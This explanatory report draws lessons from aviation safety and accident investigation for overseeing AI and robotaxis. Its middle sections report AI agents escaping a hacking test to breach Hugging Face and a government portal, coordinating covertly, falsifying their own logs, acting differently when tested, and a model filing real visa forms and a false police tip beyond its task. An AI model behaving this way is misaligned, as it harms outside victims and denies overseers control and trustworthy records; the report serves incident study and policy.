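Researchers led by a group at MIT have proposed pilot training as a model for teaching doctors to use AI. They estimate, according to Engineers Ireland, that an airline captain needs 1,500 flight hours and about 15 years of preparation, including a degree and time as a copilot. But doctors already have long general training, and the Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They usually lack the equivalent of a type rating for each AI system. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could not run a full course on each, so it would have to concentrate on the tools where staff are supposed to catch errors that could seriously harm patients.

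EASA wants the human role in an AI system to be "clear and workable". It suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the applicant has handled alerts, explanations, override and training. EASA also says that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Skitka's results suggest that this exemption needs a strict test, because a person who has seen the tool's answer is no longer fully independent of it.

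Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and organisations that use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", taking into account their training and the context of use. It set no exam or minimum number of hours, so it was much weaker than a type rating. A July 2026 law amended parts of the Act, so the current wording may differ.

The other duty is human oversight of high-risk systems. The 2024 text requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because the July 2026 law postponed them along with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

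For some biometric identification, the Act also calls for two people to verify each match separately. Separate verification is important because a second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment, where pairs worked at the same screen.

### When a trained person is not enough

Training cannot make a person an adequate safeguard if the system is much better at the task. Suppose a model misjudges 1% of scans and a doctor misjudges 5%, independently of each other. They will disagree on 5.9% of scans, and the model will be right in about 84% of those cases. A doctor who always overrules the model raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, while one who always defers to it leaves the rate at 1%. The doctor helps only by recognising the 16% of disagreements in which the model is wrong, or by sending disagreements for another test. Doctors also face pressure to agree with the system.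 Allan Tucker, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that a doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that decision.

A high volume of outputs can also make human oversight less reliable. Checking 10,000 outputs a day at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, or more than ten people's working days. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, each of ten checkers will see one about every two working weeks. Attention tends to drift in jobs like this. In the 747 simulator, pilots reported thinking about unrelated things 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on, and 5% when it was off. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors. A hospital or company could have people check only the doubtful cases, but the software that selects those cases would then be part of the safeguard and need its own evidence that it works.

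Time can be the hardest limit on human intervention. Surprise makes people slower and less reliable, and according to a study for EASA, it can make pilots abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Suppose the landing aid is guiding an aircraft through thick fog and makes an error 60 metres above the ground. At a descent rate of 4 metres per second, the aircraft is 15 seconds from impact, and it needs 5 of those seconds to start climbing. The pilot has at most 10 seconds to notice the error, accept that it is real and react. A Boeing test pilot took longer than that to respond to a false MCAS activation. In these conditions, an independent monitor has to start the climb without waiting for the pilot.

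## Reporting and investigating incidents

Suppose a monitor makes an aircraft climb away from a foggy runway, and the aircraft lands safely on the second attempt. Perhaps only the two pilots know how close they came to the ground. The airline and the maker of the landing aid can learn from the event only if the pilots report it and somebody works out why it happened. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of such events, and the NTSB investigates accidents and some of the more serious incidents, but neither organisation regulates aviation.

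### Confidential reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

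The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but does not learn who files the reports.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file a report. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and send the reporter a dated receipt. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish a selection of reports in a public database.

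The receipt matters because the system offers limited immunity. The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within 10 days and has no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

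ASRS has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. The reports are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often, because people choose whether to report. The waived penalty also gives them more reason to report mistakes that radar has already recorded. If pilots report 10% of misunderstood clearances one year and 20% the next, the number of reports doubles even if pilots make no more mistakes. Ten reports of a wrong distance at ploughed runways would be enough for the landing aid's maker to start an inquiry, but the maker could not tell from them whether the error happens on one approach in 1,000 or one in a million.

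### Accident investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, sets the international rules for investigating aviation accidents. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. Indonesia led the investigation of the Lion Air crash, for example, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the 737 MAX. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publish a final one within a year.

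The NTSB was originally tied to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department, as it later did over the 787's battery. The president nominates the five members who lead the NTSB, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

With about 400 employees, the NTSB cannot employ experts on every aircraft, so it uses a "party system". It invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to help establish the facts under its direction. The FAA always takes part, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to. The parties can suggest conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board's five members vote on the "probable cause".

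The obvious weakness is that a manufacturer helps investigate its own product, often while facing lawsuits over it. But the NTSB has some power over the parties. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation after Boeing discussed unpublished details with reporters.

Much of the evidence comes from two recorders. One stores at least 25 hours of data, such as speed, height and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. Searchers recovered Air France 447's recorders from the Atlantic seabed almost two years after the crash. Without them, investigators could hardly have established that the pilot kept pulling the nose up.

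The Department of Transportation has to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, but it may refuse to adopt the recommendation. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. By January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737, the FAA had only proposed a rule, and the proposal covered only new aircraft. Nobody switched off the 737's voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the evidence. Congress required the longer recordings later that year.

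### AI incident databases

For AI, the closest equivalent to ASRS is a group of public databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 3,805 reports about 815 incidents in 2025 (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). Members of the public submit reports from journalists, academic papers and official inquiries, and human editors assign each one to an incident. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* warned that such databases depended on volunteers and unsteady donations.

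One entry concerns a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. One news report led with the 24 workers who went to hospital, and another with the 54 who needed treatment. People who run other warehouses would need to know why the robot hit the can, but a news report written the same week can rarely explain that.

The total also depends heavily on who is counting. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Neither figure is a useful measure of how dangerous AI is, because both leave out events that no journalist heard about, including most of what happens inside AI companies.

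Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The arrangement resembles the airlines' agreement not to compete on safety, but outsiders could not tell how much the companies used it.

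### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of how well two OpenAI models could hack. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in it on July 21. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (Smith, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which sources said OpenAI had not noticed for a week. OpenAI's technical report states that the company detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI detected the behaviour late. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face repaired its systems and found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

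OpenAI's report describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, agents compromised an internal system, which led to an outage. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the public learned about the break-in at OpenAI itself in August, after the company's researchers described it. The United crew's near miss in 1974 was a similar warning, but United had no way to reach TWA's pilots, whereas the earlier events and the later breach in this case happened at the same company.

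OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI slowed its work on new models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026).

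Other developers then found similar events of their own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

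### Steps in an AI investigation

About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies (the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance on such events. According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. This is close to what accident investigators do, though several steps are harder with AI.

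#### Preserving the evidence

The nearest equivalent to a flight recorder for an AI system is a complete log of the text the model received, everything it wrote, the tools it used and the results they returned. This log exists only if somebody builds the system to keep one. Investigators also need the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and its settings. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Like a cockpit voice recording, this reasoning is often revealing, but it may not give the real causes of what the model did.

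Storage is a weak reason to delete logs, because text takes up little space. A million words take up about 6 megabytes, so 10,000 transcripts that long would fit in 60 gigabytes. By comparison, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require developers to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

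Keeping the log trustworthy is harder. An agent with enough access may be able to change its own log, whereas pilots cannot edit a flight recorder in the air. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A small part of the agents' activity was also missing from the data the researchers received. Logs therefore need to go to a separate system that the agent cannot write to, and the US guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs.

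Someone also has to read the transcripts. The three investigators had six days and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

#### Identifying the agent

An aircraft can be identified by its registration number, but a government website that receives a strange request usually can't tell whether it came from a person or an AI agent, let alone whose agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. The Australian prime minister said the company told his government on September 10, in an email to a general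 inbox.

Developers could give each agent an identifier that appears both in their own logs and in the requests the agent sends. The victim of an incident could then contact the right company the same day. This works less well for open-weight models because anybody can download and run them, and the developer has no logs of what they do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore proposes extending reporting duties to the companies that deploy models as well as those that develop them.

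Investigators also have to establish who, if anyone, told the agent to do what it did. The US guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, in a way that compromises its operator's controls. An event generally falls outside that definition if an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The two cases can look identical to the victim but need different fixes.

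#### Reproducing the behaviour

Engineers like to confirm an explanation by making the failure happen again. This is easy with a fixed network like the one in the landing aid, if someone has saved the image, because the same input gives the same output. Language-model agents' failures are much harder to repeat. The agents usually choose each word partly at random, and fixing the random numbers may not be enough. Computers round during long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which can tip a close choice between two words. One different word early on may lead the agent to act differently from then on.

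Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 90% chance of repeating each one. The chance that it repeats all 50 is

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005$$

or about 1 in 200. Investigators don't need an exact repeat, only the same kind of behaviour. But if that appears in one run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at all.

To reproduce an incident, investigators also have to recreate the model's surroundings. Anthropic's model looked for the real visa form only after the practice form failed to load, so an investigator who tested it with a working practice form might have found nothing wrong. In the Hugging Face breach, each agent's surroundings included messages from hundreds of other agents. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and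 investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Failure to reproduce the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it won't happen again.

#### Finding organisational causes

The NTSB's 787 investigation covered Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's oversight as well as the short circuit. A similar investigation of OpenAI would examine who approved the test with some safeguards off, what managers did after the events in May and early July, and why they had not acted on employees' warnings about security.

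The outside investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were also outside their scope, according to the investigators' report. As a result, they explained in detail what the agents did but said much less about why the company was unable to prevent it.

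The one organisational clue in OpenAI's report is its conclusion that safeguards the company already used in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An NTSB investigator would want to know why the most capable model ran without them in a hacking test.

#### Publishing and tracking the fixes

The NTSB publishes its factual evidence as well as its conclusions, whereas OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. The investigators could say whether they thought a removal was important, and they state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that, while editing the report, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, which is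 a good argument for having investigators who don't need an invitation.

After publishing a report, the NTSB keeps a public record of each recommendation and whether the response was acceptable. In its report, OpenAI promises tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. No public body in the United States has the job of checking that OpenAI does these things, or that other developers fix the same weaknesses.

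### What developers have to report

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but their rules differ on almost every important point. The table shows the rules for developers of the most advanced models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury or death from loss of control or from access to stolen weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some dangerous deception of the developer | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Incidents involving a developer's models |
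| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Immediately |
| Near misses | Mostly excluded | The 2025 bill included some potential harms; lawmakers later amended it | No separate duty | Voluntary guidance invites reports |
| Publication | Anonymous annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report by a new state office | No general duty | None announced |

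California's law was the obvious one to apply to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI is based there. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The breach injured nobody, which ruled out most of the law's triggers. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Whether this exclusion applies is debatable, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Even if it did not apply, the state would still have had to find that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

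The narrow threshold was partly deliberate. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that legislators weakened a duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. New York's bill at the time also covered events that had only the potential for serious harm. To reduce opposition, SB 53's supporters had also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

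OpenAI notified the European authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Europe's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The White House demand is the broadest and least defined. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. That process could eventually affect California too. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the state may let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

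A short reporting deadline also achieves little if it runs from the date of discovery. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so almost all of the delay came before discovery. A law could shorten that delay by requiring developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within, say, a week.

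### Proposals for better reports and an independent investigator

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Most of them respond to something that went wrong that year.

| Recommendation | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents communicated in unexpected ways two months before the breach |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began in an internal evaluation |
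| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the limits of their work |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to an agent | OpenAI learned of the June breach in Australia in August |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The investigators' data left out some of the agents' activity |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A candid report can help someone sue or prosecute the company |
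| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes |

The recommendation on near misses needs a threshold. If a developer runs a million agents a day and one in 10,000 ignores a minor restriction, reporting every case would mean 100 reports a day. A regulator could ask for a monthly summary of such cases and a full report only when an agent gets past a security control. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the policy goal as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. A system meant for learning, like ASRS, can take in many small events, while one meant for enforcement needs fewer, better-documented ones.

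Independent investigation would require a new body or new powers for an existing one. The NTSB already investigates some AI incidents, but only in transport, such as the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency.

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill later that month to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board's design closely follows that of the NTSB. It would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses, but its reports would not assign legal fault.

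The board's scope would be much narrower than the NTSB's, however. As Johnson describes it, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The breach of Hugging Face, a private company, might not qualify unless the board treated it as evidence of a wider weakness in the AI supply chain. A false tip to the police, or a model that gives a nurse the wrong dose, would almost certainly not qualify.

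In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Bipartisan support improves its chances, but Congress remains divided on AI. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats want new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing ones. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. It plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These briefings could be useful, but they can't replace investigators who have the power to demand documents.

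#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States recently had a board of this kind for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It was modeled on the NTSB and began work in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were federal officials and private experts who kept their ordinary jobs, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Even so, its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had a poor security culture.

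Supporters saw that the board was vulnerable. The Department of Homeland Security's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed making it permanent and having outside members serve in a personal capacity rather than for their employers. In 2024, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill so that "no future presidential administration could abolish it", according to The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown*. Congress passed neither bill. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

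An AI board would therefore need to be established by law and have subpoena power and full-time staff. Markey's bill would create one with subpoena power and a technical staff of engineers and forensic experts. The board would still depend on Congress for money and on the president to nominate its members.

### Objections

#### Trade secrets

A thorough investigation would need to see how a company trains and tests its models, which is information valuable to competitors. The Hugging Face investigation is fairly reassuring here, because although OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning and removed some figures, the investigators judged that this did not compromise their conclusions. Aircraft makers also have trade secrets, and US law restricts the NTSB from disclosing them except when necessary to protect health and safety. The important difference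 is that the NTSB decides what to disclose, whereas OpenAI made that decision for the report on its own models.

Security is a better reason for withholding details, since a full account of how agents broke into a system could help someone else do it. Investigators could give those details to other developers and publish only the general lessons.

#### Liability

Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. A company that expects its report to be used against it will tell its lawyers to write it. Matias and Zhang say New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

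Aviation rules restrict certain uses of safety information but don't protect companies from all consequences. Courts may not admit the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though plaintiffs can use its staff's factual reports and gather their own evidence. ASRS waives penalties for honest mistakes but not for deliberate violations. The US military goes further and keeps some testimony to safety investigators out of legal proceedings. A House subcommittee has proposed protected disclosures for AI incidents in the Defense Department, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

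GovAI's pilot of safe harbours could work on similar terms. A developer that reported an escaped agent within three days of discovering the escape might avoid a fine for it, but would still have to compensate the victim. The safe harbour should not protect a developer that knew about the weakness and did nothing, because companies could then avoid fines for negligence by reporting the incident.

#### Too few comparable events

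Aviation has had tens of thousands of accidents to learn from, many in similar aircraft. Serious AI incidents are few, and developers replace their models every few months, so an explanation of why one model misbehaved may be out of date by the time anyone publishes it. Matias and Zhang add that no standards exist for AI incident reports, which makes incidents hard to compare.

Investigators don't rely mainly on statistics, which weakens the objection. Two battery failures on the 787 were enough for the NTSB to find causes at both Boeing and the FAA. Near misses also add a lot of evidence, as the TWA crash showed. The events of 2026 were fairly similar, too. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, agents reached real systems from what was supposed to be a test, and in at least three cases the company took weeks or longer to notice. Those are failures of containment and monitoring, and fixing them will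 still benefit a developer after it retires the model involved.

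## Self-driving cars as a test of certification

Learned components already control large numbers of cars on public roads, where a failure can kill people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in more than ten American cities. The industry's record also includes a fatal test crash, a criminal case over a false report, and studies comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers. This record is therefore the best available evidence of how aviation's practices work for AI outside aviation.

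### Why roads strain the aviation model

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and the pilots flying near them are trained. A self-driving car shares the street with children, cyclists and drunk drivers, and nobody controls the traffic as a whole. Manufacturers can't train pedestrians in how their cars behave. Streets can also change overnight because of roadworks, floods or parades.

Software changes quickly too. Waymo's safety statistics combine crashes from all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each to support firm conclusions. The record therefore covers a series of systems, some of which no longer exist, whereas an aircraft's type certificate covers one design.

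In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls, but it doesn't approve designs before sale. Its standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well software drives. A maker whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. According to an older RAND paper, the exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. A maker that keeps the steering wheel and lets software do the driving may need no federal approval.

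Roads are easier than the air in one respect because a car can usually stop, but stopping can also cause harm. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports that Waymo cars have delayed emergency crews and worsened large traffic jams.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents cover most of the engineering work. None of them is compulsory under US federal law.

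| Document | What engineers have to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find dangerous malfunctions and develop parts with matching rigour | Harm when nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | Find situations in which a working system is dangerous | How many undiscovered situations are acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Apply both approaches to AI, including its data and training | How accurate a network has to be |
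| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole vehicle and have someone independent assess it | How safe the vehicle has to be |

ISO 26262 grades each dangerous malfunction in three ways: severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can rarely prevent the harm. In effect, engineers add the numbers. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 require C, B and A. (Aviation's letters run the other way, with A the strictest.)

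Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane at motorway speed. Severity is 3 and exposure is 4. If almost any driver could steer back, controllability is 1 and the total is 8, so the steering software needs level B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is 3 and the total is 10, so the same software needs level D. Removing the driver therefore makes much of the car's equipment harder to certify, even if the equipment hasn't changed.

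ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to deal with the known hazards and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. Deciding when to stop testing is difficult because tests that find nothing new may have covered the wrong situations, and the manufacturer sets its own criterion for stopping.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for much the same evidence as EASA's learning assurance. UL 4600 adds long lists of things a safety case might omit, which partly answers the complaint that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. However, it sets no pass mark for driving, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

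### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

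| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Classified her as a vehicle again, still without predicting movement |
| 3.9 | 45 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane |
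| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found it could no longer steer around her, and held back from braking for one second |
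| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |

The system detected the woman about 108 metres away. Braking at its limit of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 28 metres. But whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

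Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. By a rough calculation, braking as hard as the system allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20.

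Volvo's emergency braking could have helped, but Uber disabled this independent backup whenever its own system was driving and had not fully replaced it. Volvo and Uber thought that the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

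That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings from its in-car cameras. The NTSB also blamed the company's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

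The car's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, so an analysis limited to malfunctions would have missed the main problem. ISO 21448 is meant to identify hazards that occur without a malfunction. Road testing hadn't revealed the problem, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. They started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If $F$ is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of completing $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. As with failure-free hours, 95% confidence requires this chance to be 5%:

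$$(1-F)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance, and a single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release, and recommended other testing methods, pilot studies, and rules that change as evidence arrives.

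Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and counts every crash regardless of fault.

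| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The reduction in the first row depends partly on an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be very large, at about 74%.

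Waymo produces these figures about its own cars, so *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is an important check. IIHS, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because federal rules don't require companies to report it.

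Some of the reduction in injuries with driverless cars comes from the cars being empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, somebody was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its crashes that deploy airbags have fallen by about as much as its crashes that injure someone. This is a good argument, and most of the benefit probably comes from better driving.

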